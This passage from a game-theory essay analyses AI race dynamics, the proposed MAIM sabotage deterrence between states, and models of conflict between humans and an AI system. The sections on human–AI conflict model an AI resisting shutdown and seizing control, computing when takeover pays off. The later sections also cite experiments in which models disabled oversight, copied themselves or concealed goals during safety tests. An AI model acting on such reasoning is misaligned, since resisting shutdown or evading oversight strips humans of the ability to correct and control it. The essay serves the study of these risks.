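A second racer might add to the danger by pushing the first to cut more corners, or by making war more likely. If the added danger exceeds G, the best reply to a racer is to hold back, as in Chicken. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility among the extensions of their model. Under their own assumptions, they find that Chicken arises only in conditions they consider unrealistic, such as a catastrophe that benefits everyone. It arises much more naturally if the danger grows with the number of racers. Chicken would bring a different problem, because each side has a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what.

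The last row of the table matters for Katzke and Futerman's argument. Two of their three dangers fall mainly on the country that builds ASI, since it is the one that rivals would attack and the one whose government might be overthrown. Suppose that a country pays an extra private cost k for accelerating, on top of the shared cost c. The confidence it needs in order to hold back falls from G/c to

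(G − k)/c

With c = 2 and k = 0.8, the required confidence is 40% instead of 80%. If k exceeds G, holding back is best whatever the other country does, so no confidence is needed. A threat of sabotage is one way to raise k.

At the other extreme, a country that expects its rival to race may treat the catastrophe as something it can't affect. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI despite acknowledging the danger, even though the standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that they would wait. In Tan's model, ruin lowers both players' payoffs, so the loss cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting the rival do so. The loss deters a player only if that player bears it in a way the rival does not.

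The same reasoning applies to companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe. In the model, firms race when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

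An example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it safely and nothing to the others, and that it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster with a payoff of −60 for every firm. Building it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm's expected payoff is −12 if it stays out and −8 if it joins with an even chance of winning. So executives may sincerely warn that AGI could kill everyone and still spend billions on building it.

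As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors make the race more dangerous, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. According to Dziuda, extra resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, which is a problem for proposals that simply ration computing power. It can also help if one firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, because its rivals should then slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Firms therefore have a selfish reason to support rules that bind the whole industry.

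### What a two-by-two table leaves out

Another view is that a two-by-two game has too few strategies to describe the race. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the two countries can make the race safer without slowing it. Sharing a method for keeping AI under control while competing as hard as before is neither holding back nor accelerating. Roussel and colleagues propose adding a third strategy, in which a state puts more effort into safety but continues developing. If this strategy slows development only slightly, it may appeal to a state that is far from confident enough to pause.

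The table also assumes that somebody wins at a single moment. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on questions including whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI, when governments may not know how close anyone is. If AI improves gradually and a rival can catch up, A and B will be close together and G will be small. If the country that comes second can copy the winner cheaply, B may even exceed A, in which case there is no reason to accelerate. Katzke and Futerman accept much of this and limit their argument to ASI because they doubt that AGI or a slower transformation would give its first developer a decisive advantage.

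Countries are also not single players. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces elections every four years, so a policy that is best for the country over decades may be bad for the people who have to adopt it. Most of the models also assume that both sides see the same risks. If the United States thought c was 3 and China thought it was 1, the United States would be in a Stag Hunt and China in a Prisoner's Dilemma. China would accelerate, and so would the United States if it understood this. Persuading one government of the danger therefore achieves little until the other believes it too.

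Both governments now seem to take the danger more seriously. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' September meeting. But ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that same month that each country sees the other as the problem. A government that thinks this way may fear the catastrophe as much as its rival does and still have much less than the 80% confidence it would need to hold back.

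## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A country that doesn't trust its rival to hold back could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang based a deterrence scheme on this threat. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear standoff.

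MAIM is meant to deter any state from racing to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would be in danger whether or not that state kept control of its AI, so they would try to stop it. They could begin with covert sabotage of training runs, escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. One proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs carries out AI research without human help.

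The scheme is partly a prediction and partly advice. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states would be tempted to sabotage each other's projects even without the scheme, so it would be safer for them to discuss beforehand what would provoke an attack and to let each other check for it.

### When sabotage deters and when it is credible

Suppose state A can race for superintelligence or refrain, and state B decides whether it would sabotage a race or tolerate it. Success is worth G to A and does harm H to B. Sabotage works with probability p, in which case A loses L. If B attempts sabotage, it loses an expected amount E through escalation, whether or not the sabotage works. A's payoff is listed first.

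| | B would sabotage | B would tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | (1 − p)G − pL, −(1 − p)H − E | G, −H |
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If B would sabotage, racing does not pay when (1 − p)G − pL is zero or less, which means

p ≥ G/(G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 5, sabotage has to work at least 2/3 of the time. B's threat is credible if sabotaging is better for B than tolerating once A has started to race:

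pH > E

B prefers sabotage to tolerating the race only if the harm from A's race (H), times the chance that sabotage averts it (p), exceeds the expected harm from escalation (E). If p = 0.8, H = 20 and E = 4, B expects −8 from sabotage and −20 from tolerating the race, so B would sabotage. A therefore expects −2 from racing and refrains, and neither side attacks.

Nuclear retaliation fails this test because it comes too late to prevent the attack, whereas sabotage can still stop a rival from finishing its project. Hendrycks and Khoja make this distinction when they describe MAIM as preemption, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it.

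The expected harm from escalation depends on the chance of war and on how bad war would be. If war would reduce B's payoff by 200, ten times as much as A's success would, B should accept at most an 8% chance of war to carry out the sabotage above. If B thinks A's success would be as bad as war, it should accept up to an 80% chance. Much of the argument about MAIM's credibility is therefore about how leaders would compare domination with war. Wildeford and Delaney suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They also doubt that superintelligence must lead to domination, because the gap between countries may stay small, the laggard may steal the leader's model, and nuclear arsenals may survive.

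Wildeford and Delaney also point out that A can try to deter the sabotage. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Like other threats of retaliation, this one is hard to believe, because carrying it out would not bring the project back. But with the numbers above, B would leave the project alone if it thought the chance of retaliation was only a little more than 8%. Schelling's argument that a small risk of a terrible war is enough to deter applies here to the saboteur.

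### Whether sabotage would stop a project

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by an individual author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage would delay a project rather than stop it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams have commonly sabotaged each other covertly and kept racing at a slower pace. These exercises are the closest thing to behavioural evidence on MAIM, but the essay acknowledges that the sample is small, and the effects of sabotage in them depend on what their designers believe.

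If sabotage would delay A's project only briefly, the threat deters A less and B has less reason to carry it out. If A loses only 1 instead of 5 when sabotaged, sabotage has to work 91% of the time to deter A. B prevents less harm if A will finish a year later anyway, unless B can use the year to catch up or negotiate.

The ability to rebuild does not by itself change how often sabotage has to work. Suppose A can start again after every attack, with the same odds and the same loss each time. Racing until it succeeds is worth

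G − pL/(1 − p)

which is also zero at p = 2/3. Below that rate, though, a persistent A is certain to succeed eventually. At p = 0.6 it needs two and a half attempts on average, and B has escalated each time only to postpone the result.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. In the matrix, this makes L zero, so racing is the better choice unless sabotage is certain to work.

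B could increase A's loss, L, by threatening to attack other targets too. To deter A, L must be at least 10 if sabotage works half the time, and at least 40 if it works a fifth of the time. But once A has raced, the extra attacks would punish A without averting any harm, so the threat to carry them out is no more credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation. MIRI also warns that punishment is more likely to escalate than an attack that only disables the project.

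Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. It could steer A away from the most dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and towards slower ones. If the slower method is worth R to A, sabotage has to work only often enough that

p ≥ (G − R)/(G + L)

With R = 3, the required rate falls from 67% to 47%. This is a better case for MAIM than the claim that it would keep states from building superintelligence at all, but it only holds if B can tell the methods apart.

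They also think sabotage would work fairly well, because frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, answers that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The disagreement depends partly on whether stopping a project means disabling a few enormous sites or hundreds of smaller ones. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to depend less on any one site as methods for training across several sites improve.

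### Knowing when to attack

B can sabotage only a race that it detects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that detection is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges. If B detects a race with probability d and sabotage then works with probability p, the chance of stopping the race is dp. When sabotage works 80% of the time, B has to detect at least 83% of races for the threat to deter.

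It's also unclear what B should look for. MIRI notes that progress towards automated research is gradual, so A could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can extend its abilities after training in ways they did not foresee. If a recursion runs quickly enough, B may identify it too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, and that red lines need not be exact. They argue that the United States has never specified which cyberattack would provoke nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. That is weak evidence, just as a decade without an attack on an airport is weak evidence that its patrols work.

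False alarms are at least as dangerous as missed races. Suppose B thinks there is a probability r that A's project really is a bid for superintelligence. Sabotage is worthwhile for B if

r × pH > E

With p = 0.8, H = 20 and E = 4, that means any r above 25%, so B would attack even projects that are probably harmless.

Mistaken attacks can undo the deterrent by making restraint worse for A than racing. If B notices 90% of races, A's expected payoff from racing is −0.8. If B also attacks by mistake with probability f when A refrains, A's expected payoff from refraining is −4f. Once f is above 20%, A does better to race.

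Rehman and colleagues say that, in the worst case, both sides would study each other's AI with near-paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries the danger of misjudged attacks, and that MAIM would reduce this danger through inspections and regular talks. Inspections would help, since they reduce both missed races and false alarms. But MIRI considers the plan to obtain them by threatening sabotage circular, because B cannot make a convincing threat about projects it cannot yet see.

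### Does the scheme have an equilibrium?

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the objection that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not settle into one is wrong as stated. In the matrix above, if sabotage works less than 2/3 of the time, A races in equilibrium, and B sabotages if pH exceeds E and tolerates the race if it does not.

The argument behind the objection does show that the equilibrium may not be peaceful. A state that expects an attack can still do better by racing than by holding back, because superintelligence offers an enormous prize and sabotage may only delay the project.

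| Value of success, G | How often sabotage must work if L = 5 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% |

An infinite prize would not strengthen the argument. A player who valued success infinitely would be indifferent between a 1% chance of it and a 99% chance, so the player could no longer use expected payoffs to choose between them. Nash's theorem also assumes finite payoffs.

Suppose that watching A and keeping attacks ready lowers B's payoff by 1.2, and that A cannot see whether B is ready. The game then has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so both sides have to mix, as in the treaty inspection game. With the earlier payoffs, B is ready 5/6 of the time in equilibrium and A races 10% of the time. Sabotage then takes place in about one case in twelve, so the scheme is less stable than it is meant to be.

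### Root's models of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, June 2026) begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. To use invented payoffs, this can happen if each country gets 10 when neither sabotages the other, gains 2 by sabotaging, and loses 5 when sabotaged.

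| Your payoff | Rival leaves you alone | Rival sabotages you |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave the rival alone** | 10 | 5 |
| **Sabotage the rival** | 12 | 7 |

Sabotage is better by 2 whatever the rival does, so both countries sabotage and get 7 instead of 10.

In MAIM, sabotage is a response to racing, and nobody has to carry it out if the threat succeeds. In Root's opening game, a country benefits from the sabotage itself. This kind of sabotage doesn't deter racing, because a country that expects to be sabotaged whether or not it races gains no safety by holding back.

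Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition can sustain a truce under the payoffs above. A country that breaks the truce gains 2 once and then loses 3 in every later round of mutual sabotage. If each round has at least a 40% chance of being followed by another, the threat of ending the truce for good is enough to sustain it. But the threat only works if the victim can still retaliate. A breakthrough that disarmed the loser would prevent the later rounds of mutual sabotage and so remove the reason to keep the truce.

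In the final version, Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI, which could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. In the example, suppose both countries lose c if either one sabotages, perhaps because a sabotaged laboratory cuts corners on safety. If c is greater than 2, the game is a Stag Hunt, so the countries would also need to trust each other not to sabotage.

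If the main risk of catastrophe comes from the rival's AI itself and sabotage slows it down, a greater risk gives a country more reason to sabotage. Fear of catastrophe therefore favours cooperation only if the countries believe that working together would reduce the danger more than attacking each other would.

### A race without a second strike

Deterrence may have to work before anyone deploys AGI, because a state that has fallen behind a rival with a working AGI may be unable to retaliate (Tan 2026, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a revised draft of the model that appeared in December 2025).

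Suppose a safe AGI is worth V to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying lowers a state's payoff by 1. The AGI is safe with probability 0.8, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by D. Deploying first is worth 0.8V − 0.2D − 1, and letting the rival deploy is worth −0.2D. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, as it did in the discussion of the AGI race, and a state deploys whenever V is above 1.25.

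In Tan's nuclear comparison, a first strike succeeds with probability 0.8. If it fails, retaliation lowers the attacker's payoff by D. Waiting preserves the peace and has a payoff of 0, so the attacker strikes only if V is above (1 + 0.2D)/0.8.

| Cost of catastrophe, D | Lowest V that triggers AGI deployment | Lowest V that triggers a nuclear first strike |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 50 | 1.25 | 13.75 |
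| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 |

With these numbers, the last column also gives the value at which a state with no rival would find it worthwhile to deploy AGI. Tan calls the range between the two values the suicide region. In this region, a state deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. A worse catastrophe widens the region.

The columns differ only because of what happens when a state waits. Tan assumes that if one state waits, its rival will deploy. If the rival would wait too, the AGI race would have the same threshold as the nuclear standoff. Tan's players can only lead or follow, but a state that could disable its rival's project could safely wait. The threat of sabotage also penalizes only the state that races, so the penalty doesn't cancel out.

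Tan also considers a state that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of a safe result at 0.9 and the rival's at 0.8, deploying first gains it an extra 0.1 × D by preventing the rival's riskier attempt. Such a state races more eagerly the more it fears catastrophe. The same belief gives it a reason to sabotage the rival, and both states may believe their own AGI would be safer.

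Sharing the prize reduces the pressure to deploy early. If the follower gets 40% of the value, the lowest V that triggers deployment rises from 1.25 to 6.25. A credible promise to share would also lower H in the sabotage matrix and give B less reason to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly treats preventive war as most plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

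### Hardening, strikes and bargains in 2026

Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation. Under his alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would protect its own by hiding, dispersing and hardening it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over trying to restrict the pace of AI.

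Hendrycks and Khoja regard heavy hardening as an escalation. Suppose B can sabotage A's project with an 80% chance of success today but only a 10% chance once A has finished hardening it. With H = 20, the expected harm averted falls from 16 to 2, below the escalation cost of 4. B has to attack before A finishes or give up the option, so the hardening could start the conflict.

Mazarr's plan looks much safer if superintelligence arrives as he expects, in many small steps and unevenly across fields. If a single step by A would harm B by only 4, B would not sabotage even an unprotected project, because 0.8 × 4 is less than B's loss from escalation. He also reports that neither government seems to expect a sudden, decisive defeat. This supports his plan for now, but he accepts that crossing a single dramatic threshold could change their minds.

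Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes a September report that calls for the United States to hold readiness drills in response to China's AI development, with strikes on Chinese data centres among the options. Drills could make a strike more likely to succeed and the threat more believable, but they would also give China a reason to disperse its data centres before the threat could achieve anything. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. A site in a third country might tempt an attacker unwilling to hit its rival's homeland, though attacking it would risk drawing the host country into the conflict.

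Salib would have the United States threaten to throttle China's AI progress unless China accepts a deal on pace that binds both countries. Throttling by withholding chips is much less likely to lead to war than destroying data centres. The bargain matters as much as the threat. In the sabotage matrix, if restraint brought A benefits worth 6 instead of nothing, the threat would have to work only 27% of the time to deter a race, instead of 67%.

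## Conflict between humans and an AI system as a two-by-two game

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the AI system itself a player, whereas in the games about racing and sabotage the players are governments and companies, and AI is the prize or the danger. Their AI has goals that conflict with people's and can anticipate what people will do. It is powerful enough that people can't reliably control it, but it couldn't defeat them without risk.

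Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the AI pursues its own goals, it wastes the company's computers, so the company has a reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the company. The AI can't achieve its goals once it is shut down, so it has a reason to resist. Each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disable the other for good. In each pair of payoffs, the humans' payoff comes first.

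| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking is better by 1,000 if the other side attacks and by 2,000 if it doesn't, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. This ranking assumes that a successful attacker takes whatever survives and that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a Stag Hunt or Chicken, and say they chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That is a good reason to design laws for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it isn't evidence that this game is the default. In an earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they wrote that humans and AIs "will be trapped" in this game, which they changed to "will likely be trapped" in the published version.

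### Protecting the AI from deletion

Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects the worst. Suppose instead that the law forbids deleting the AI but lets its owner put it to work. The only equilibrium is then for the humans to put the AI to work and for the AI to obey, which gives the AI 1,500 and the humans 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and the humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

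The legal right is also fragile, because the law has to give the AI more than 1,000 and leave the humans more than 3,000, which is impossible if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999. Salib and Goldstein overstate the problem when they conclude that no such right could then produce a safe equilibrium, because safety declines gradually as the value of an attack falls below 4,000. If the law guarantees the AI 1,001 and leaves the humans 2,998, the game has a mixed equilibrium in which the AI attacks only 0.2% of the time. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,500, the AI attacks 33% of the time.

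Their objection about credibility is stronger. This right takes from the humans whatever it gives the AI, so they will always be tempted to repeal it.

### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In their example, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a one-sided attack.

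The game is then a Stag Hunt, as they say themselves, so each side still needs some confidence in the other. If peaceful trade is worth V in total, trading is better than attacking when the chance that the other side will also trade exceeds

1,000/(V − 4,000)

| Number of deals | Value of peace, V | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,334 | 10,002 | 17% |

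Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting the rights while AIs are still weak would provide some of this confidence, because humans would be giving something up, which would show that they meant it. The law would also give both sides a focal point.

The model ignores discounting, which counts later payoffs for less. With discounting, even an endless series of deals can be worth too little to keep the peace, so Salib and Goldstein are wrong to write that including it would in general just require more deals. If each deal counts for δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.99, the whole series is worth only 300. The condition is fairly mild with one deal a day, since a payoff a year away has to count for at least 80% of the same payoff today, but almost no player would meet it with one deal a year. The case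 for trade therefore depends on how often the two sides deal and how much each deal is worth. It also requires that neither side know which deal will be the last, or peace would break down by backward induction.

### The confrontation incentive

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) derives the AI's payoffs from a model of shutdown. The AI receives a reward r in every period in which it runs, and each period counts for γ times as much as the one before. While humans are in control, they shut it down with probability p per period. If the AI tries to seize control, it always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown, but this reduces its payoff by C and it also loses the first period's reward.

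Value of cooperating = r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Value of seizing control = γr/(1 − γ) − C

The confrontation incentive, Δ, is the value of seizing control minus the value of cooperating. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, cooperating is worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − C, so the AI gains by seizing control if C is below 48.75.

| γ | p | C | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 1 | 47.75 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50 | −1.25 |
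| 0.9 | 10% | 3 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5 | −1.26 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | −0.33 |

Saklakov then lets the humans choose between trusting the AI and preempting it by shutting it down, while the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. If Δ is negative, the AI's best response to trust is to cooperate. The humans' best response to cooperation is to trust, because a working AI is useful to them, so mutual peace, in which the humans trust and the AI cooperates, is an equilibrium. If Δ is positive, the AI fights whenever the humans trust it, so mutual peace is not an equilibrium. If Δ is zero, mutual peace is still an equilibrium by Nash's definition, because the AI gains nothing by switching, although Saklakov rules it out.

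The model keeps p, the risk of shutdown, the same even when humans trust the AI, though humans who trusted it would presumably not shut it down. If p were zero, Δ would be −C − r, which is negative for every AI, however patient. The AI in this model fights only to escape shutdown, so a believable promise not to shut it down would be enough for peace. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the risk of shutdown would have to be below about 0.02% per period. Saklakov concludes that the AI's goals have to be aligned with people's, but the formulas support credible promises equally well. Such promises would be less effective in Salib and Goldstein's game, where an attacker also gains resources.

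### How much each side depends on the other

A 2025 extension of Salib and Goldstein's model varies the starting assumptions. If the AI runs supply chains and power grids while people maintain the hardware, an attack destroys things the attacker needs. With moderate dependence, humans no longer have a dominant strategy, but the AI still gets 4,000 from attacking alone and only 3,500 from peace, so both sides attack. With deep dependence, the AI gets 3,000 from attacking alone and humans get 2,000 from doing the same, while peace gives each side 4,000. This is a Stag Hunt, in which humans should hold back if they think the AI is more than 20% likely to hold back, and the AI should hold back if it thinks humans are more than 33% likely to do so.

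Another version replaces humanity with the company that built the AI. While the AI needs the company's computers, the game is a Stag Hunt. Once the AI can manage without them, a one-sided attack gives it a payoff of 5,000, and attacking becomes its dominant strategy. Peace is therefore most likely early on, unless something replaces the AI's dependence on the company.

In a version with a government, each side attacks about 77% of the time in the mixed equilibrium. A side that is more than about 23% sure the other will hold back therefore does best by holding back too, so peace needs rather little trust. This contradicts the extension's interpretation of the 77% figure as a strong bias towards conflict.

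The extension also gives each side a third option. The AI can make its removal damaging, and the government can share resources and some political power with it under safeguards. According to the extension, the only pure equilibrium is for both sides to choose these options. But with the payoffs given, mutual attack is also a pure equilibrium, because neither side gains by switching alone. The third options only weakly dominate attacking, which isn't enough to rule out that equilibrium.

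### What an AI system's payoffs are

In all these models, the AI has stable payoffs. Salib and Goldstein require only that it have goals, meaning that its behaviour tends to bring about particular states of the world, whether or not it feels anything. Such a tendency amounts to a payoff function only if it stays the same when irrelevant details change. The language models that played matching pennies often chose whichever action the prompt listed first, and other language models cooperated less when the moves had different names. A player whose choices depend on such details doesn't have stable payoffs over outcomes. However, those models were answering short prompts. Companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals for much longer, and those systems may be more consistent.

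The usual reply is that the exact goal doesn't matter, because an AI can achieve almost any goal better if it is running. Saklakov relies on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. But "most" refers to reward functions drawn at random, and developers don't train AI systems by drawing goals at random. Even if an AI prefers to avoid shutdown, conflict with humans may not be worth it. In the last row of Saklakov's table, the AI faces a 50% risk of shutdown every period and could seize control without any losses, but it cares so little about the future that it still does better by cooperating.

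Salib and Goldstein also cite experiments in which models that expected to be replaced tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves to another server. In one study, the models schemed when doing so served an objective in their prompt, which is better evidence of strategic reasoning than of lasting goals. In another, models concealed their goals during safety tests, which is stronger evidence of such goals.

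Even if an AI has stable payoffs, people may not be able to find out what they are. Salib and Goldstein write that nobody knows how to check what goals a system has, but they argue that their proposal depends only on behaviour, which people can observe. But the same behaviour can fit several sets of payoffs, and an AI that reasons strategically might behave well until attacking would give it a higher payoff. Saklakov adds that even if the goal is known, calculating Δ for a complex system may take an impractical amount of computation.

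### Who counts as one player

Salib and Goldstein defend treating "humans" and "AIs" as single players by noting that classic models of war treat states the same way. They add that millions of copies of a system would act as one player if they had identical goals and could coordinate. Identical copies can still have different payoffs, though. Copies that all want people to discover more prime numbers agree about every outcome, but if each copy wants to keep itself running, they disagree about some outcomes, and humans could offer some of them a deal at the others' expense.

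Humanity is even less like a single player. Salib and Goldstein point out that the company gets the benefit of shutting down a misaligned AI, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. Suppose that a shutdown is worth 5 to the company and carries a 10% risk of retaliation, in which humanity would lose 1,000 and the company would bear 1% of that loss. The company goes ahead because it gains 5 and expects to lose only 1 from retaliation, although humanity as a whole expects to lose 100. They answer that law coordinates people who would otherwise act separately. This helps their proposal, because a law that protected the AI would restrain the company even if humanity as a whole had no wish to attack.

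### When the AI becomes much stronger

Trade keeps the peace between humans and AIs only while humans have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could still have something to offer long after AIs are better at every task, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300. An AI that is short of chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers. Salib and Goldstein concede that this fails if the AI is short of something people also need, such as energy.

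Comparative advantage shows only that trade is worth something, but peace requires trade to be worth more than attacking. The lawyer saves $200 by hiring the accountant, but that saving would do little to protect the accountant if the lawyer could take her house without being punished.

Salib and Goldstein's other argument is that war is wasteful. If it destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more. The argument still holds when one side is stronger, but the weaker side gets worse terms. If the AI would win 95% of the time, it expects 76% from war and humans expect 4%. A split that both prefer to war then leaves humans with between 4% and 24%.

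If the odds will shift from even to those odds, humans can fight now for an expected 40%, or wait and get at most 24%. A one-shot matrix can't represent this incentive to fight early. Salib and Goldstein call it a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. They use it to argue that merely protecting AIs from deletion is not enough, and that trade avoids the trap by creating new wealth. The amount of new wealth needed depends on the later split. A 24% share beats 40% of today's resources if the total grows by more than two thirds, but a 4% share does so only if the total grows more than tenfold.

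They would also slow the shift, by forbidding AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without oversight. Humans could meanwhile invest in defences, such as an imperfect off switch or a system that would destroy chip production if an AI took over. These measures could keep an AI's payoff from attacking low, but the legal limits work only as long as humans are strong enough to enforce them.

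Economic rights could help an AI grow strong enough to win. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict is practically assured without rights, so at worst the rights delay it. They accept, however, that a later war could be harder for humans to win. Their reply depends on the original game being a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is instead a Stag Hunt, peace may be possible without the rights, and granting them could create a new danger.
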